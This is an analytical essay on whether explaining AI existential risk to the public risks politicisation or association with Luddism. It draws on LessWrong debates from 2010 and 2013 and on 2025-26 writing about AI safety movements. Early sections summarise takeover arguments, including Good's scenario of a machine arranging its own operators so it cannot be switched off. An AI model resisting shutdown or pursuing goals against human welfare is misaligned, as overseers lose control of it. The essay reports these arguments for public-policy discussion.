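# Explaining AI existential risk to the public: the dangers of politicisation and of association with Luddism

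## The worry and what it predicts

AI existential risk is the risk that advanced artificial intelligence causes human extinction or permanently ends humanity's control over its future. A small number of researchers began working on it around 2000, and for years some of them were wary of explaining it to the public. They feared that people would take up the concern without understanding it, attach it to a dislike of technology or to one political party, and so make the problem harder to work on. Others thought that only wide public concern would make the builders of AI take care. Members of the website LessWrong had debated both positions by the end of October 2013, before today's AI systems existed, so we can now treat their arguments as predictions and check them.

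### The argument, and why it is hard to give briefly

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that humans dominate the planet mainly because they are good at reasoning, planning and doing science, and that a machine much better at these things could come to dominate humans. Holden Karnofsky (2012), a critic of the people who made the argument, summarised its steps in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*. Within 20 to 100 years, someone may build a computer vastly more intelligent than humans in every relevant way. It will pursue some goal, and humans will be unable to stop it from reshaping the world to suit that goal. The outcome therefore depends heavily on whether the goal fits what humans want, and the advocates thought it would not unless the builders took great care. One LessWrong commenter explained why with a schematic case. Designers want X, but they also care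 about Y and Z, which they protect with rules. A sufficiently ingenious machine finds a way to X that obeys every rule and still ruins Y and Z. Writers of the time called a powerful AI whose goals conflict with human welfare "unfriendly AI", or UFAI. Today's systems acquire their aims, so far as they have any, through training rather than from a written formula, but developers still cannot reliably check what a system has learned to pursue.

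Each step of this argument invites a separate objection. One is that people would simply switch the machine off. The statistician I. J. Good replied in 1970 that the machine could recommend who should operate it, recommend that they be well paid, and later replace them with robots. *AI Risk & Opportunity*, by Luke Muehlhauser (writing as lukeprog, 2012), collects this and other early arguments. A listener who accepts Good's answer must still accept that intelligence does not bring kindness. The listener has probably also seen films in which robots revolt out of resentment or are harmless companions, and there is no past case to point to. LessWrong's users called this difficulty "inferential distance", meaning the number of steps between what a listener already believes and the conclusion.

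Much of the early argument came from one small organisation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute held an annual public conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006 to 2012, then sold the conference and renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In 2009 Yudkowsky also founded LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning well. Its core texts were the Sequences, a long series of his essays. Other readers arrived through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR), his very long work of fan fiction.

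### Luddites and politicisation

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816. The attacks began among the stocking knitters of Nottinghamshire and spread to Yorkshire and Lancashire. The men claimed to follow a General Ludd, who did not exist. Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812, and the authorities hanged seventeen men at York the following January. Many of the knitters had worked with machines all their lives. They objected to particular uses of machines, such as making shoddy stockings on wide frames, and to employers who hired untrained workers and cut pay. But by 1959, when the novelist and physicist C. P. Snow called literary intellectuals "natural Luddites", the word meant someone who disliked or failed to understand technology. It is now mostly a dismissive label.

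Luddism has long been connected with AI risk. The earliest entry in Muehlhauser's timeline is an 1863 essay in which Samuel Butler predicted that machines would replace humans as the dominant beings on Earth, and recommended destroying every machine. In the passage about the off switch, Good imagined the machine having its "neo-Luddites" ridiculed and then imprisoned.

Politicisation happens when a question that experts and officials have mainly handled becomes a contest between political parties. This takes more than disagreement. AI researchers have disagreed for decades about how dangerous advanced AI would be, but in 2013 it would have been hard to guess a researcher's view from their vote, as one easily can when an issue is partisan. The usual mechanism is the party cue, a signal from a party's leaders or media that tells supporters what people like them think. Few voters have time to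 study a technical question, so many follow the cue, and anyone who later changes their mind seems to be joining the other party. Pollsters can measure the result as a partisan gap. If 70 per cent of one party's supporters want a law and 40 per cent of the other's do, the gap is 30 percentage points. Salience, meaning how much an issue is on voters' minds, is a separate quantity and can rise a long way while the gap stays small.

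### The LessWrong thread of October 2013

In late October 2013 a LessWrong user called ColonelMustard published a post titled *MIRI strategy*. It scored only 3 but drew 96 comments. ColonelMustard could not understand why MIRI had produced no non-technical pamphlet, post or video to persuade people that unfriendly AI was a serious concern, and thought this should be its top priority. ColonelMustard saw two options for MIRI. It could try to build the first powerful AI itself and make it friendly, which would be hard for an organisation of its size, or it could persuade a great many people of the danger. A convincing demonstration might reach a million people, whereas a new theorem was only one theorem. Wider concern would also almost certainly bring in money. ColonelMustard had been persuaded in about 20 minutes of conversation, so the job did not look especially hard. The post proposed writing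 the case in plain English, testing it on people such as a management consultant who has never read LessWrong, perhaps comparing two versions, revising until the responses stopped improving, and then asking every donor and reader to pass it on.

Muehlhauser, who was MIRI's executive director, answered that pamphlets work for wells in Africa but would not work for AI risk. MIRI had once tried a four-page pamphlet, and "it accomplished nothing". Yudkowsky's early appeals about AI had drawn people interested in future technology, who responded more or less randomly to the basic arguments. The Sequences and HPMOR drew people interested in thinking well, who in MIRI's experience were much more likely to do something useful. Muehlhauser had not given up on direct appeals altogether, and mentioned a 25-minute talk given at Facebook and two smaller technology companies. In another reply, someone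 on MIRI's side guessed that winning five useful people might take 1,000 pamphlets about wells, or 100,000 about self-improving AI. Another commenter argued that MIRI's ideas had begun to reach the mainstream, through the AI textbook authors Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig among others, and that the next step was to reach the "relevant elite audience" rather than the mass one.

ColonelMustard asked to see the pamphlet and observed that one failure was weak evidence against pamphlets in general. That seems right, but the two sides also defined success differently. When someone asked what "taking seriously" meant, ColonelMustard described a person who at first finds the idea ridiculous but comes to worry about it and agrees to read more. MIRI was counting people who would go on to do useful work. A good pamphlet might well produce thousands of worriers and hardly any researchers. Whether that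 is a success depends on what the worriers then do, including in politics.

In its strategy for the year, MIRI (2013) had already announced that it had given up its conference and rationality training and now did "one thing: research". On 27 October, a day or two before the thread began, its leaders met Karnofsky, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. In the transcript that MIRI (2014) released, Yudkowsky says they are trying to gather a community of people who do research, more than people who will influence somebody else. MIRI's *Our mid-2014 strategic plan* (2014) left most public outreach to groups at Oxford, Cambridge and MIT and to a few individuals. The policy lasted until 2023, when MIRI concluded that the release of ChatGPT had changed what people were willing to discuss.

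A user called ChristianKl objected that convincing people in Greenpeace of the danger of unfriendly AI risked associating the concern with "luddites". If a broad public came to care about the topic "without really understanding it, it gets political". ChristianKl thought it better for a smart young person at MIT to first hear of the danger from someone "he can intellectually respect". The important audience, in ChristianKl's view, was the people who might one day build a powerful AI, and they needed to understand that they were not clever enough to contain it. If they mostly met bad arguments for the danger, they would dismiss the people making them and trust their own ability. ChristianKl cited quarrels over genetically modified food as a parallel, and argued that regulators had succeeded on mercury pollution but failed on carbon dioxide, the more partisan issue.

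One persistent opponent did not share this worry. The opponent expected each party to attach its own connotations to the issue, but said that if the public really started worrying about unfriendly AI, "that's kind of the goal here". Universities would then have to address the problem seriously, and Google would say publicly that it was taking precautions. AI researchers who had argued with Yudkowsky and remained unconvinced might resent the argument's popularity, but they would have to answer it. ChristianKl objected that pressing people to address an argument does not stop an AI from killing anyone. The opponent replied that it does if they learn something while addressing it.

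Part of the disagreement was about time. ChristianKl thought 30 years was a valid planning horizon, which left room to recruit capable people slowly. The opponent pointed out that a campaign might need five years to take effect. Elsewhere in the thread, an AI researcher estimated that machines with general human ability were at most 10 to 20 years away. On that estimate, slow recruitment is much less attractive, even if ChristianKl was right about Greenpeace.

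The opponent also asked whether less public awareness would be better for the climate change cause. Another commenter replied that the outcome to fear most was "overreaction followed by a backlash of dismissal", which would be "far worse than obscurity". Someone else cited the inventor Ray Kurzweil as a warning, arguing that people took him less seriously because he had heavily promoted the "singularity", a predicted moment of runaway technological change. Others were unpersuaded because Google had made him a director of engineering.

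### An earlier complaint, about MIRI itself

Three years earlier, a LessWrong user called multifoliaterose had made a related case in *Existential Risk and Public Relations* (2010), but blamed Yudkowsky's remarks. Multifoliaterose, then a graduate student in pure mathematics, knew many clever people and thought they should take existential risk more seriously. Most of those who had heard of Yudkowsky did not find Yudkowsky's claims credible. They had come across remarks that seemed to rank Yudkowsky's work above that of almost everyone alive, and their distaste spread to the cause. According to the post, listeners who discount a speaker's claim also think less of whatever else the speaker stands for, whether or not the claim is true. People who had never come across the remarks would then avoid the topic so as not to look foolish. Multifoliaterose concluded that donating to the Singularity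 Institute probably did harm, and urged donors to hold back until its staff were more careful. Carl Shulman, another participant in these discussions, thought the institute's net effect was still positive.

In a note added to the top of the post in February 2014, the author wrote that it had rested on "a somewhat unrepresentative picture" of the institute, that the concerns had mattered less than the author once thought, and that the criticisms no longer applied to MIRI. This mostly withdrew the verdict on the organisation. The claim about how listeners react to a discredited speaker remains, but there is little evidence for it beyond one student's acquaintances.

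The 2010 post makes ChristianKl's remedy look less simple. ChristianKl wanted to protect the idea by keeping it among people whom a technical student would respect. But in 2010 the idea's leading theorist was putting technical students off while writing for a small, highly educated readership, so keeping quiet in public would not have helped. One commenter on the post hoped to avoid party politics by framing the issue so that neither Democrats nor Republicans had an obvious position on it, and thought that the strangeness of the subject might even be an advantage.

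### Four predictions and a counter-prediction

The case for caution in these discussions comes down to four claims:

1. Poor messengers put technical people off.
2. Wide concern without understanding turns partisan.
3. Partisan issues are harder to legislate on.
4. Alarm is followed by dismissal that also hits researchers.

The opponent predicts instead that publicity will force AI researchers to address the problem. None of the participants had data on any of these claims, and each claim needs to be somewhat more precise before evidence can support or undermine it.

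The claim about messengers conflates who is speaking with how good the argument is. ChristianKl worried about both the "luddite" messenger and the bad argument for a true conclusion. An experiment can separate the two by giving engineers or computer science students the same text attributed to different people. The claim gains support if they agree less when the text is attributed to an anti-technology campaigner. It loses support if the attribution makes no difference, or if many safety researchers turn out to have entered the field through popular alarm. The AI researcher in the thread offered a rival explanation, that many colleagues remained unconvinced because MIRI had never published a proper technical argument for its fears. If so, a more respectable messenger with the same argument would do no better.

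If ChristianKl is right that concern turns partisan, the gap between the parties should widen as more people hear about the risk. Concern that grows at a similar rate in both parties would be evidence against the claim. The result depends a good deal on what the survey asks, because voters may divide over whether government should regulate AI companies, as they do over regulating most industries, while agreeing that the technology is dangerous. The phrase "without really understanding it" adds a second testable claim. If the gap turned out to be widest among the best-informed voters, ChristianKl would be right that the issue becomes partisan but wrong about the reason, and teaching people more would not make it less partisan.

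The claim about legislation is harder to test. One could compare similar bills from before and after the parties took opposing positions, or issues that differ in partisanship and little else. Such pairs are rare, because parties tend to fight over the measures that cost most, which would be hard to pass anyway. The claim would gain support if bills passed with votes from both parties while the partisan gap was small, then stalled once it widened. It would be weaker if a party governing alone passed strong laws because its voters had come to care about the issue. The case for keeping quiet would also be weaker if an issue stayed free of party conflict but still produced no law because nobody pressed for one. The political harm follows only if the second and third claims are both true, since a partisan gap does little harm if it doesn't obstruct legislation.

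The commenter who feared a backlash described the result as "far worse than obscurity", which means that concern would end up lower than before the alarm began. A fall from the peak proves little, because interest in most subjects fades after a peak. The commenter did not mention researchers, but if the backlash matters for their work, it should show in their funding, recruitment and access to officials. A good test would be a prominent forecast of disaster whose date passes without one. The fear would be justified if researchers who never endorsed the forecast lost standing along with those who did, and unjustified if attention settled at a higher level than before and their work kept growing.

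For the counter-prediction to be right, companies and universities would have to do something new after a burst of public concern, and do it because of that concern. Announcements are weak evidence, as ChristianKl's retort implies, since a firm under pressure can publish a statement of principles and carry on as before. Better evidence would be a delayed release, a larger share of staff working on safety, or a test that the developer can fail. All of this could happen while some bright students at MIT rolled their eyes, so the opponent and ChristianKl may both turn out to be right. A long period of public worry in which the people building AI changed nothing of substance would refute the opponent.

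## Arguments for and against taking AI risk to the public

The LessWrong users of 2013 feared that wide concern would turn partisan, but they said little about how this would happen. Writers in 2025 and 2026 have suggested several ways. Some blame the parties' habit of opposing each other, and some blame the people whom a popular movement attracts. Others think that prominence alone is enough to make the issue partisan, or that campaigners make it partisan by talking about other issues too. Nearly all of them write about the United States, and much of their reasoning depends on its two dominant parties and on a Senate that needs 60 votes out of 100 to pass most laws.

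### Opposition by reflex

The simplest account of politicisation is that American parties tend to take opposite sides. Suppose prominent Democrats start talking about AI risk more than Republicans do. Republican voters notice who is talking, and Republican politicians see an advantage in disagreeing. After a few years, opposing AI safety laws is part of Republican identity, although hardly anyone in either party has examined the case for them. Republicans can then block new laws by filibuster for as long as they hold 41 Senate seats.

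Climate change is the usual precedent for politicisation. Republicans have become much more sceptical of climate science since the 1990s. *Party Cues in the News* (Merkley and Stecula, 2020) attributes this to a backlash against leading Democrats, whose support for the science made Republicans more likely to reject it.

Effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good through evidence and reasoning, funded much early AI safety work. Some of its members explain the danger of politicisation with punctuated equilibrium, a theory by the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones. According to the theory, a few agencies, committees and interest groups handle an issue in technical terms most of the time and adjust policy in small steps. Then a disaster, a new moral framing in the media or a social movement pushes the issue into general politics, where the parties fight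 over it and policy changes suddenly. A public campaign could push AI into general politics in the same way, and the sudden change might drastically weaken safety rules.

These writers use gun control as their example. Before the 1980s, officials and experts mostly treated guns as a matter of crime prevention. In the "Revolt at Cincinnati" at its 1977 convention, the National Rifle Association turned from hunting, conservation and marksmanship to defending the right to bear arms. Views on guns then became tied to party and identity. Some states now let people carry guns without a permit, while others have expanded background checks or let courts take guns away from people they judge dangerous.

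The example supports the fear less well than it seems. A pressure group changed the politics of guns by redefining the subject, which is different from one party adopting a cause and the other turning against it. Politicisation also didn't stop legislation, but led to stricter laws in some states and looser ones in others. Some restrictions still have wide support in both parties, such as barring people under domestic-violence restraining orders from buying guns. Anyone who thinks a few modest measures would make AI safe could accept a similar outcome. It would be much worse for someone who thinks strict rules must apply everywhere, because a company can train its models wherever the law is loosest.

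The LessWrong user garrison (2026), in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, thinks the reflex does not work this way for an issue as popular as regulating AI companies has become. A politician who takes up a popular cause looks better, and the cause looks no worse. President Trump backed down over tariffs and over what garrison calls the occupation of Minneapolis. The criticism was intensely partisan, but it hurt because the policies were unpopular. Republican attacks on President Biden's handling of the border did not make him want a looser border. And when the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders came out against Flock cameras, which record passing cars' licence plates, many people on the right shared the post, saying they couldn't stand him but agreed. So garrison wants everyone with a large audience, partisan or not, to talk about AI risk, and wants funders to support groups on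 the right too.

The tariff and Minneapolis examples show a president giving way to pressure, which matters a good deal if, as garrison believes, Trump is the one person who could order a halt to frontier AI development. But they reveal little about what Republican voters came to think of the critics' cause. Only the camera example shows people accepting a cause from the other side, and the evidence for it is a run of social media posts. Climate change is also a difficult case for garrison, because Republicans were much less sceptical before the backlash that Merkley and Stecula describe, and that did not prevent it. AI risk may fare better as an issue because climate policy threatened to raise fuel prices for ordinary people, whereas limits on the most advanced models would fall first on a handful of companies.

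A second reply is that AI may become a partisan issue, but that this would not be a disaster. A party that adopts an issue brings activists and donors to it. The party can sometimes pass a law without the other party's votes, as happened with the Affordable Care Act of 2010 and the Tax Cuts and Jobs Act of 2017, and when it lacks the votes it can act through government agencies. An uncontroversial idea that neither party adopts may be ignored.

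Such laws are rare, however. *Non-Party Government* (Curry and Lee, 2019) examined the votes on every law that Congress enacted from 1973 to 2016, and majority parties' attempts to pass their own agendas from 1985 onwards. The parties had become much more cohesive, but the coalitions that enacted laws were nearly as bipartisan as in the 1970s. According to the University of Maryland, majority parties clearly achieved only 10 of their 254 priorities, or 4 per cent, without support from members of the minority party and its top leaders. The 254 include priorities that failed, so a party that already has the votes faces better odds than 4 per cent. Still, a campaign that writes off one of the parties depends on the kind of one-party success that happened only about once every three years.

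### Illustration: sixty votes in the Senate

This illustration uses invented numbers to help show where the disagreement lies. Each party holds 50 seats, and a bill to restrict advanced AI needs 60 votes. Half-votes appear only because the votes are calculated from percentages.

| Situation | Support in Party A | Support in Party B | Total votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither party owns the issue | 65% (32.5 votes) | 65% (32.5 votes) | 65 |
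| Party A adopts it and Party B cools | 95% (47.5 votes) | 25% (12.5 votes) | 60 |
| Party A adopts it and Party B recoils | 95% (47.5 votes) | 10% (5 votes) | 52.5 |

With 65 per cent support in both parties, the bill passes with five votes to spare. If Party A then adopts the issue, support among its members rises by 30 percentage points, and the bill still passes if support in Party B falls by no more than 40 points, to 25 per cent. Even if every member of Party A votes for the bill, it needs votes from a fifth of Party B.

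The two sides disagree about how many members of the second party would still vote for the bill once the first had made it a party cause. People who believe in the reflex expect fewer than a quarter, while garrison thinks the bill's popularity should keep the share well above that. Neither side has offered an estimate, and opinion polls can't supply one directly, because a senator who fears a primary challenge listens more to the party's most loyal voters than to the average voter. There is also no obvious way around the 60 votes. The 2017 tax cuts avoided them through a budget procedure that covers only taxes and spending, so it is unlikely to work for a rule about testing AI models.

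The table also leaves out the chance that the Senate never votes. Suppose a quiet bill reaches the floor only one time in ten but always passes when it does, while a publicised bill reaches the floor six times in ten but faces a contested vote. Publicity is then the better choice if the publicised bill wins more than one in six of those votes. Advocates of quiet work would say that the one-in-ten estimate is far too low, while advocates of publicity would say that it is too high.

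### What a popular movement might turn into

In September 2025, *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, by the writer Anton Leicht, warned advocates against recruiting the public. It appeared two weeks before Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares were due to publish *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Leicht worries less about political parties than about what happens to a campaign when a great many people join it. He objects to movement-building as a deliberate strategy, in which funders and organisations recruit a body of supporters so that lobbyists can point to it.

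Arguments about losing control of AI are complicated and have not produced a political following on their own, so organisers of a popular movement would have to draw on fears about jobs, the environment and inequality, and on dislike of technology companies. Recruits would commit to simple demands and judge the movement by its progress towards them. But nobody knows yet which AI policies will be useful, and the answer changes with the technology. If campaigners had built a movement around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, or around rules for any model whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetical operations, their demand would already be unworkable. A small group of experts can drop such a demand quickly, but members of a popular movement may see the change as a betrayal.

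Leicht contrasts this with road safety, where campaigners can count deaths, so they can move from seat belts to car design to speed limits and show their supporters why. Nobody can see the risk of extinction go down. Some apparent victories may do harm, for example if companies stop releasing their most advanced models and use them only in-house.

A movement whose leaders cannot offer a clear demand is vulnerable to what Leicht calls movement capture, in which causes with more popular appeal take over a campaign founded for something else. The lack of a clear demand also weakens the lobbyists' pitch that voters will reward a politician for passing a particular law. If voters merely want AI regulated, the politician can satisfy them with a law that does nothing about catastrophe. The backlash against data centres is a likely candidate to take over such a campaign. Andy Masley, who worries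 about advanced AI and also spends much time correcting false claims about its environmental impact, sees that backlash as a chance to get more people thinking seriously about AI, but doubts that it will do much for safety on its own. In Transformer's late-2025 report *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Minh Nguyen, who moved from climate activism to AI safety, feared that passionate people who understand the situation poorly would overwhelm any alliance with broader anti-AI groups.

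PauseAI US campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI systems. Felix de Simone, one of its organisers, told Transformer that it welcomes people with any reason for worrying about AI so long as they accept its proposed solutions. Fixing the demand makes capture less likely, but it also makes the movement rigid, as Leicht predicted, so the approach works only if a pause remains the right thing to ask for. Leicht's example of rigidity is the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union, which united people with very different motives behind one policy and then, he thinks, could not persuade them to support another. A reader objected that much the same coalition had reassembled within a decade under the same leader, with new demands and the complaint that elites had thwarted the old ones. Movements may be more flexible than Leicht allows, although the reader agreed that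 ever-expanding demands rarely make good policy.

Leicht's next concern is astroturfing, the practice of passing off an organised campaign as spontaneous public feeling. He argues that politicians care little about the votes of 5,000 activists but a great deal about the wider public mood the activists seem to reflect. If safety funders turn out to have recruited the activists, their protest is no longer evidence of that mood, and opponents can use the discovery to dismiss people who were worried anyway. He thinks the defeated 2025 moratorium on state AI laws might have survived if its supporters had been able to accuse its opponents of astroturfing. His argument is plausible for phone calls and rallies, but politicians can also read opinion polls, whose results do not depend on who organised a protest. American politicians are also used to organised pressure from groups such as trade unions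 and industry associations, and do not ignore it just because someone paid for it.

Few people know much about AI safety, so Leicht also expects the most visible protesters to define it for everyone else, and opponents to blame researchers and policy organisations for the protesters' mistakes. He accepts that a radical flank, the more extreme part of a movement, can help moderates when the public can tell the two apart, but he doubts that it could help here, since the same funders would probably support both. Moderate organisations evidently take the danger seriously. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, parted ways with John Sherman little more than two weeks after hiring him to run its public engagement, when clips surfaced of him talking about burning down AI laboratories. The episode fits Leicht's account of how a movement embarrasses its experts, though it also shows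 that an organisation can distance itself to some extent when it wants to.

Leicht recommends small organisations that each speak for one group on one issue, rather than a movement. His model is Encode, which campaigns on behalf of young people and has made progress with legislation on child sexual abuse material. Trade unions could do the same for jobs, and artists for copyright. These groups have steady demands and offer little for outsiders to take over, and people would not blame safety researchers for their mistakes. But none of them would campaign about extinction, so the plan relies on policies won for other reasons, or on experts who use the general pressure to obtain something more specific.

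One reader was outraged that a small group in San Francisco should decide who hears about a danger to the reader's children. Leicht replied that he did not object to people engaging with the issue, only to anyone cultivating that engagement as a strategy. He added that if the public was as ready to act as the reader believed, nobody needed to build a movement. In practice it is hard to separate public engagement from strategy, because every campaign begins with somebody deciding to persuade other people, and most soon need money.

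### What happens if advocates stay quiet

Leicht wanted to protect the standing of experts and the public's vague support for regulation. In 2026 Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argued that neither is of much use if safety advocates talk mainly to one another. For years they had worked through researchers, executives and officials they could reach directly, partly because they feared that public attention would start a race to build superintelligence. The fear had some basis, since Nick Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the danger to a wide readership and also helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. But according to the essay, keeping quiet left a vacuum that others have filled.

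Industry lobbyists are among them. Leading the Future, a network of political spending committees backed by investors and AI executives, says it has raised $140 million. Populist politicians and opponents of data centres have taken up the public's anger, but they have little interest in the risk of extinction. The essay also links the vacuum to violence by individuals, particularly the April 2026 attack on the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that Congress will deal with AI one way or another, and that whichever organised groups turn up will shape the law. Existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI in a 2025 poll by Seismic, so campaigners may need allies with more popular causes to get it considered at all.

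The point about lobbyists is hard to answer, because the industry will spend its money whether or not safety advocates form a movement. The argument is harder to make about populists. Leicht could accept that they were always going to take up AI and still doubt that safety advocates help by joining them. McCoy attributes job losses and surveillance to the same cause, a small set of investors and executives with enormous power and no guardrails. A law could address that cause by taxing AI companies heavily or breaking them up, and still leave it legal to build a system that nobody can control. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, said in Transformer's earlier report that the many parts of the climate movement hold together because they all want to limit warming. Hollywood writers, residents who object to a data centre and researchers worried about superintelligence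 share no such goal.

The essay is least convincing on violence. It argues that decades of alarming messages about the climate have not produced the attacks on oil executives one might expect, and that political organising gives angry people something better to do. But the man police arrested over the attack on Altman's home had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat group, so he had already found an organised, non-violent campaign. The campaign might still have prevented other attacks, but there would be no record of them.

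### Legislating before the public notices

Some people think that advocates have little influence over whether AI becomes a partisan issue. They argue that almost any issue becomes partisan in the United States once it is prominent enough, because the two parties compete over everything and primary elections reward combative candidates. They conclude that advocates should delay partisan conflict over AI and help pass what laws they can while few voters are paying attention.

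They often cite Secret Congress, an idea that the newsletter Slow Boring set out in 2021. The idea is that Congress passes laws with votes from both parties because the public is not paying attention. Members of the opposition know that a popular, well-known law helps the president, and that their own primary voters may punish them for supporting it. An obscure bill avoids both problems because nobody counts it as a victory for the other side. The newsletter listed several laws that passed with little publicity, including a major rewrite of federal schools policy, $305 billion of infrastructure spending, a crackdown on money laundering and a ban on plastic microbeads in cosmetics. It also quoted Frances Lee, who co-wrote *Non-Party Government* and argues that a president who champions an issue tends to drive the parties further apart on it.

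A list of quiet successes is weak evidence, though. Journalists write about fights, so a bill may be obscure because the parties already agree on it. If so, keeping a contentious bill obscure would not make them agree. Curry and Lee studied landmark laws as well as routine ones and found that enacting coalitions remain largely bipartisan, which makes secrecy look less necessary than the newsletter suggests. Lee's argument about presidents is more useful. It implies that advocates of a law might do better without a president's speech in its favour.

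In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht makes the fullest case for applying this to AI. He argues that high salience makes policy volatile, and that the volatility has little to do with AI itself. AI's real effects are spread out and hard to trace, so people rely on simple stories instead. Once voters are thinking about AI and jobs, they will blame AI for unemployment that has other causes. Politicians then tie AI to the issues they were already campaigning on. Congress's decisions about advanced models come to depend on grocery prices and the national mood, which no AI expert can predict or control.

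Leicht accepts that some policies need public pressure, such as large-scale redistribution if AI displaces many workers. He suggests preparing sensible proposals for these in advance, so that politicians have good options when the pressure comes. He treats international treaties and safety rules for the most advanced models differently, because a slightly wrong version can be worse than nothing. He wants industry and safety advocates to use their political spending to persuade politicians to talk about something other than these measures for a while, so that the two sides can reach a compromise in the meantime. He argues that if the companies refuse, they invite a populist campaign that will lead to harsher laws later, so the prospect of one should make them willing to negotiate.

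This last step leaves Leicht partly dependent on the people he opposes, because AI companies have reason to compromise only if they expect public anger to reach Congress, and someone has to make that expectation credible. Leicht would answer that the anger is coming anyway. Supporters of a mass movement point to SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to follow safety plans and accept yearly outside audits. Although it was the kind of moderate measure that insiders favour, leading AI companies fought it and the governor vetoed it. Insiders have had successes too, including President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, but President Trump rescinded it, which would have been harder to do with a law passed with votes from both parties.

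Leicht admits that the democratic objection to his plan keeps him up at night, since he is proposing to delay the public's say over a technology that will affect everyone. He answers that elected representatives may try to solve a problem during their term and let voters judge the result afterwards, as with most legislation. This is less reassuring when the plan includes spending money so that candidates avoid a subject before an election, because voters then lose an opportunity to choose their representatives on that subject. Leicht's *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* forecasts a brief opening for policy just after the midterm elections of November 2026, which would be now, followed by chaos once the presidential primaries begin.

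*How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, provides some evidence about whether obscurity keeps AI policy bipartisan. It draws on a survey of 129 American state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, and traces the passage of AI laws in three states. About 65 per cent of the legislators preferred to start regulating AI at once, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties differed over how to regulate it, with 67 per cent of Democrats and 38 per cent of Republicans favouring formal government regulation.

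The bills followed a similar pattern. In 2019 Idaho's legislature voted unanimously to let the public inspect the software that helps courts decide whom to release before trial, but only after the bill's sponsor dropped a requirement that the software be shown to be free of bias. The same year, with support from both parties, Illinois required employers to tell job applicants if AI would assess their video interviews. Two years later, a group of Republicans voted against a proposal to make some of these employers report applicants' race. In Colorado a 2021 bill on AI in insurance pricing set insurers against civil rights and consumer groups and passed on a party-line vote.

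Few voters are likely to have followed Colorado's bill on insurance pricing, so it seems to have become partisan because of what it required and who supported it, with publicity playing little part. Jacobson and colleagues also suspect that some of the early agreement was a "pseudo-consensus", in which Democrats accepted weak measures as a first step and Republicans accepted them to ward off stronger ones. If so, quiet legislation may preserve agreement only while its measures are weak. This evidence is limited because only about 2 per cent of the legislators invited to the survey took part, the case studies cover only bills that passed, and none of those bills concerned extinction.

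*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, an experimental study covering several countries, casts doubt on the assumption that political argument about AI must polarise people. The study presented people with competing political narratives about the economic effects of AI and automation. The narratives shifted their policy preferences in the expected directions, but reduced both their political engagement and their support for extreme petitions. The feared polarisation did not appear, but neither did the mobilisation that a movement would need. Warnings about extinction might affect people differently from warnings about jobs.

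Leicht and his opponents agree that public pressure is better at stopping things than at designing them. Leicht takes this as a reason to keep safety rules away from it. But someone who mainly wants AI companies to slow down may not mind that public pressure is imprecise, since local opposition, lawsuits and nervous politicians all cause delay even when no particular measure succeeds. Leicht concedes that people who think catastrophe very likely will accept any progress they can get, however unreliable. The disagreement over publicity is therefore partly about how large the danger is, and about whether the remedy is a finely adjusted law or a halt.

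### Keeping to one cause

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, a LessWrong essay of July 2026, accepts that advocates must go into politics but asks them to be careful what they say there. It describes an imaginary astronomer who finds an asteroid with a 50 per cent chance of hitting the Earth. She warns Congress, goes on television, and between appearances posts constantly about zoning reform. Her views on zoning may be correct, but people will start to wonder how real the asteroid is and to see it as one more political cause.

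The essay separates politics that the mission requires, such as treaties and the licensing of powerful models, from "hobby politics", which covers everything else from immigration to the Middle East. Every opinion on hobby politics makes the movement less credible to people who do not already agree with it. Climate change is again the precedent. The issue did not stay bipartisan, despite a universal message about saving the planet. The essay attributes this partly to industries that spent decades associating the issue with the left, and partly to remedies, such as regulation and international coordination, that the left already liked. Activists then made matters worse by speaking out on every fashionable cause, which persuaded wavering Republicans that supporting climate action meant accepting those causes too.

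The author proposes three rules. Safety organisations should stay formally non-partisan and take no position on other subjects. People with more public roles should keep more of their other opinions to themselves. And the movement should cultivate champions in both parties, since a universal message will not produce them. The third rule is close to the view of garrison, who also wants to fund groups on both sides and thinks few of them would refuse the money. But garrison is happy for the champions to be as partisan as they like.

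One reader objected that the movement's aversion to the left had already done damage, because people without a left-wing suspicion of commerce had gone to work for AI companies and helped them to race. The author replied that much of the left thinks AI is a scam, which makes it a poor ally for people who think AI could end the world, and that Republicans hold power and include politicians who are seriously worried. Another reader cited Richard Stallman, the free-software campaigner, as someone who posts about countless subjects but clearly takes climate change seriously. The author thought Stallman was a better example of someone who had repeatedly harmed his own excellent ideas by communicating badly.

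Some people in AI safety believe that catastrophe would most likely come through an extreme concentration of power, in which AI first serves a few would-be dictators and then escapes their control. They see opposing concentrated power as part of the mission, so the essay's distinction gives them no reason to stop. A reader also questioned whether regulation is inherently a left-wing idea, noting that supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing British party, are split roughly in half over climate action. The reader suggested that AI safety might instead divide nationalists from internationalists.

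The essay's history of climate politics also implies that its rules would have a limited effect. Two of the three causes it gives for politicisation, a hostile industry and remedies that appeal more to one party, would operate however carefully campaigners behaved. The rules address only the third, and the essay does not estimate how much that one mattered. But the rules are easy to follow, at least for organisations that can choose their own spokespeople. A mass movement has much less control over what its members post, so keeping to one issue gets harder as the campaign grows.

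## Comparisons with earlier technologies and pollution problems

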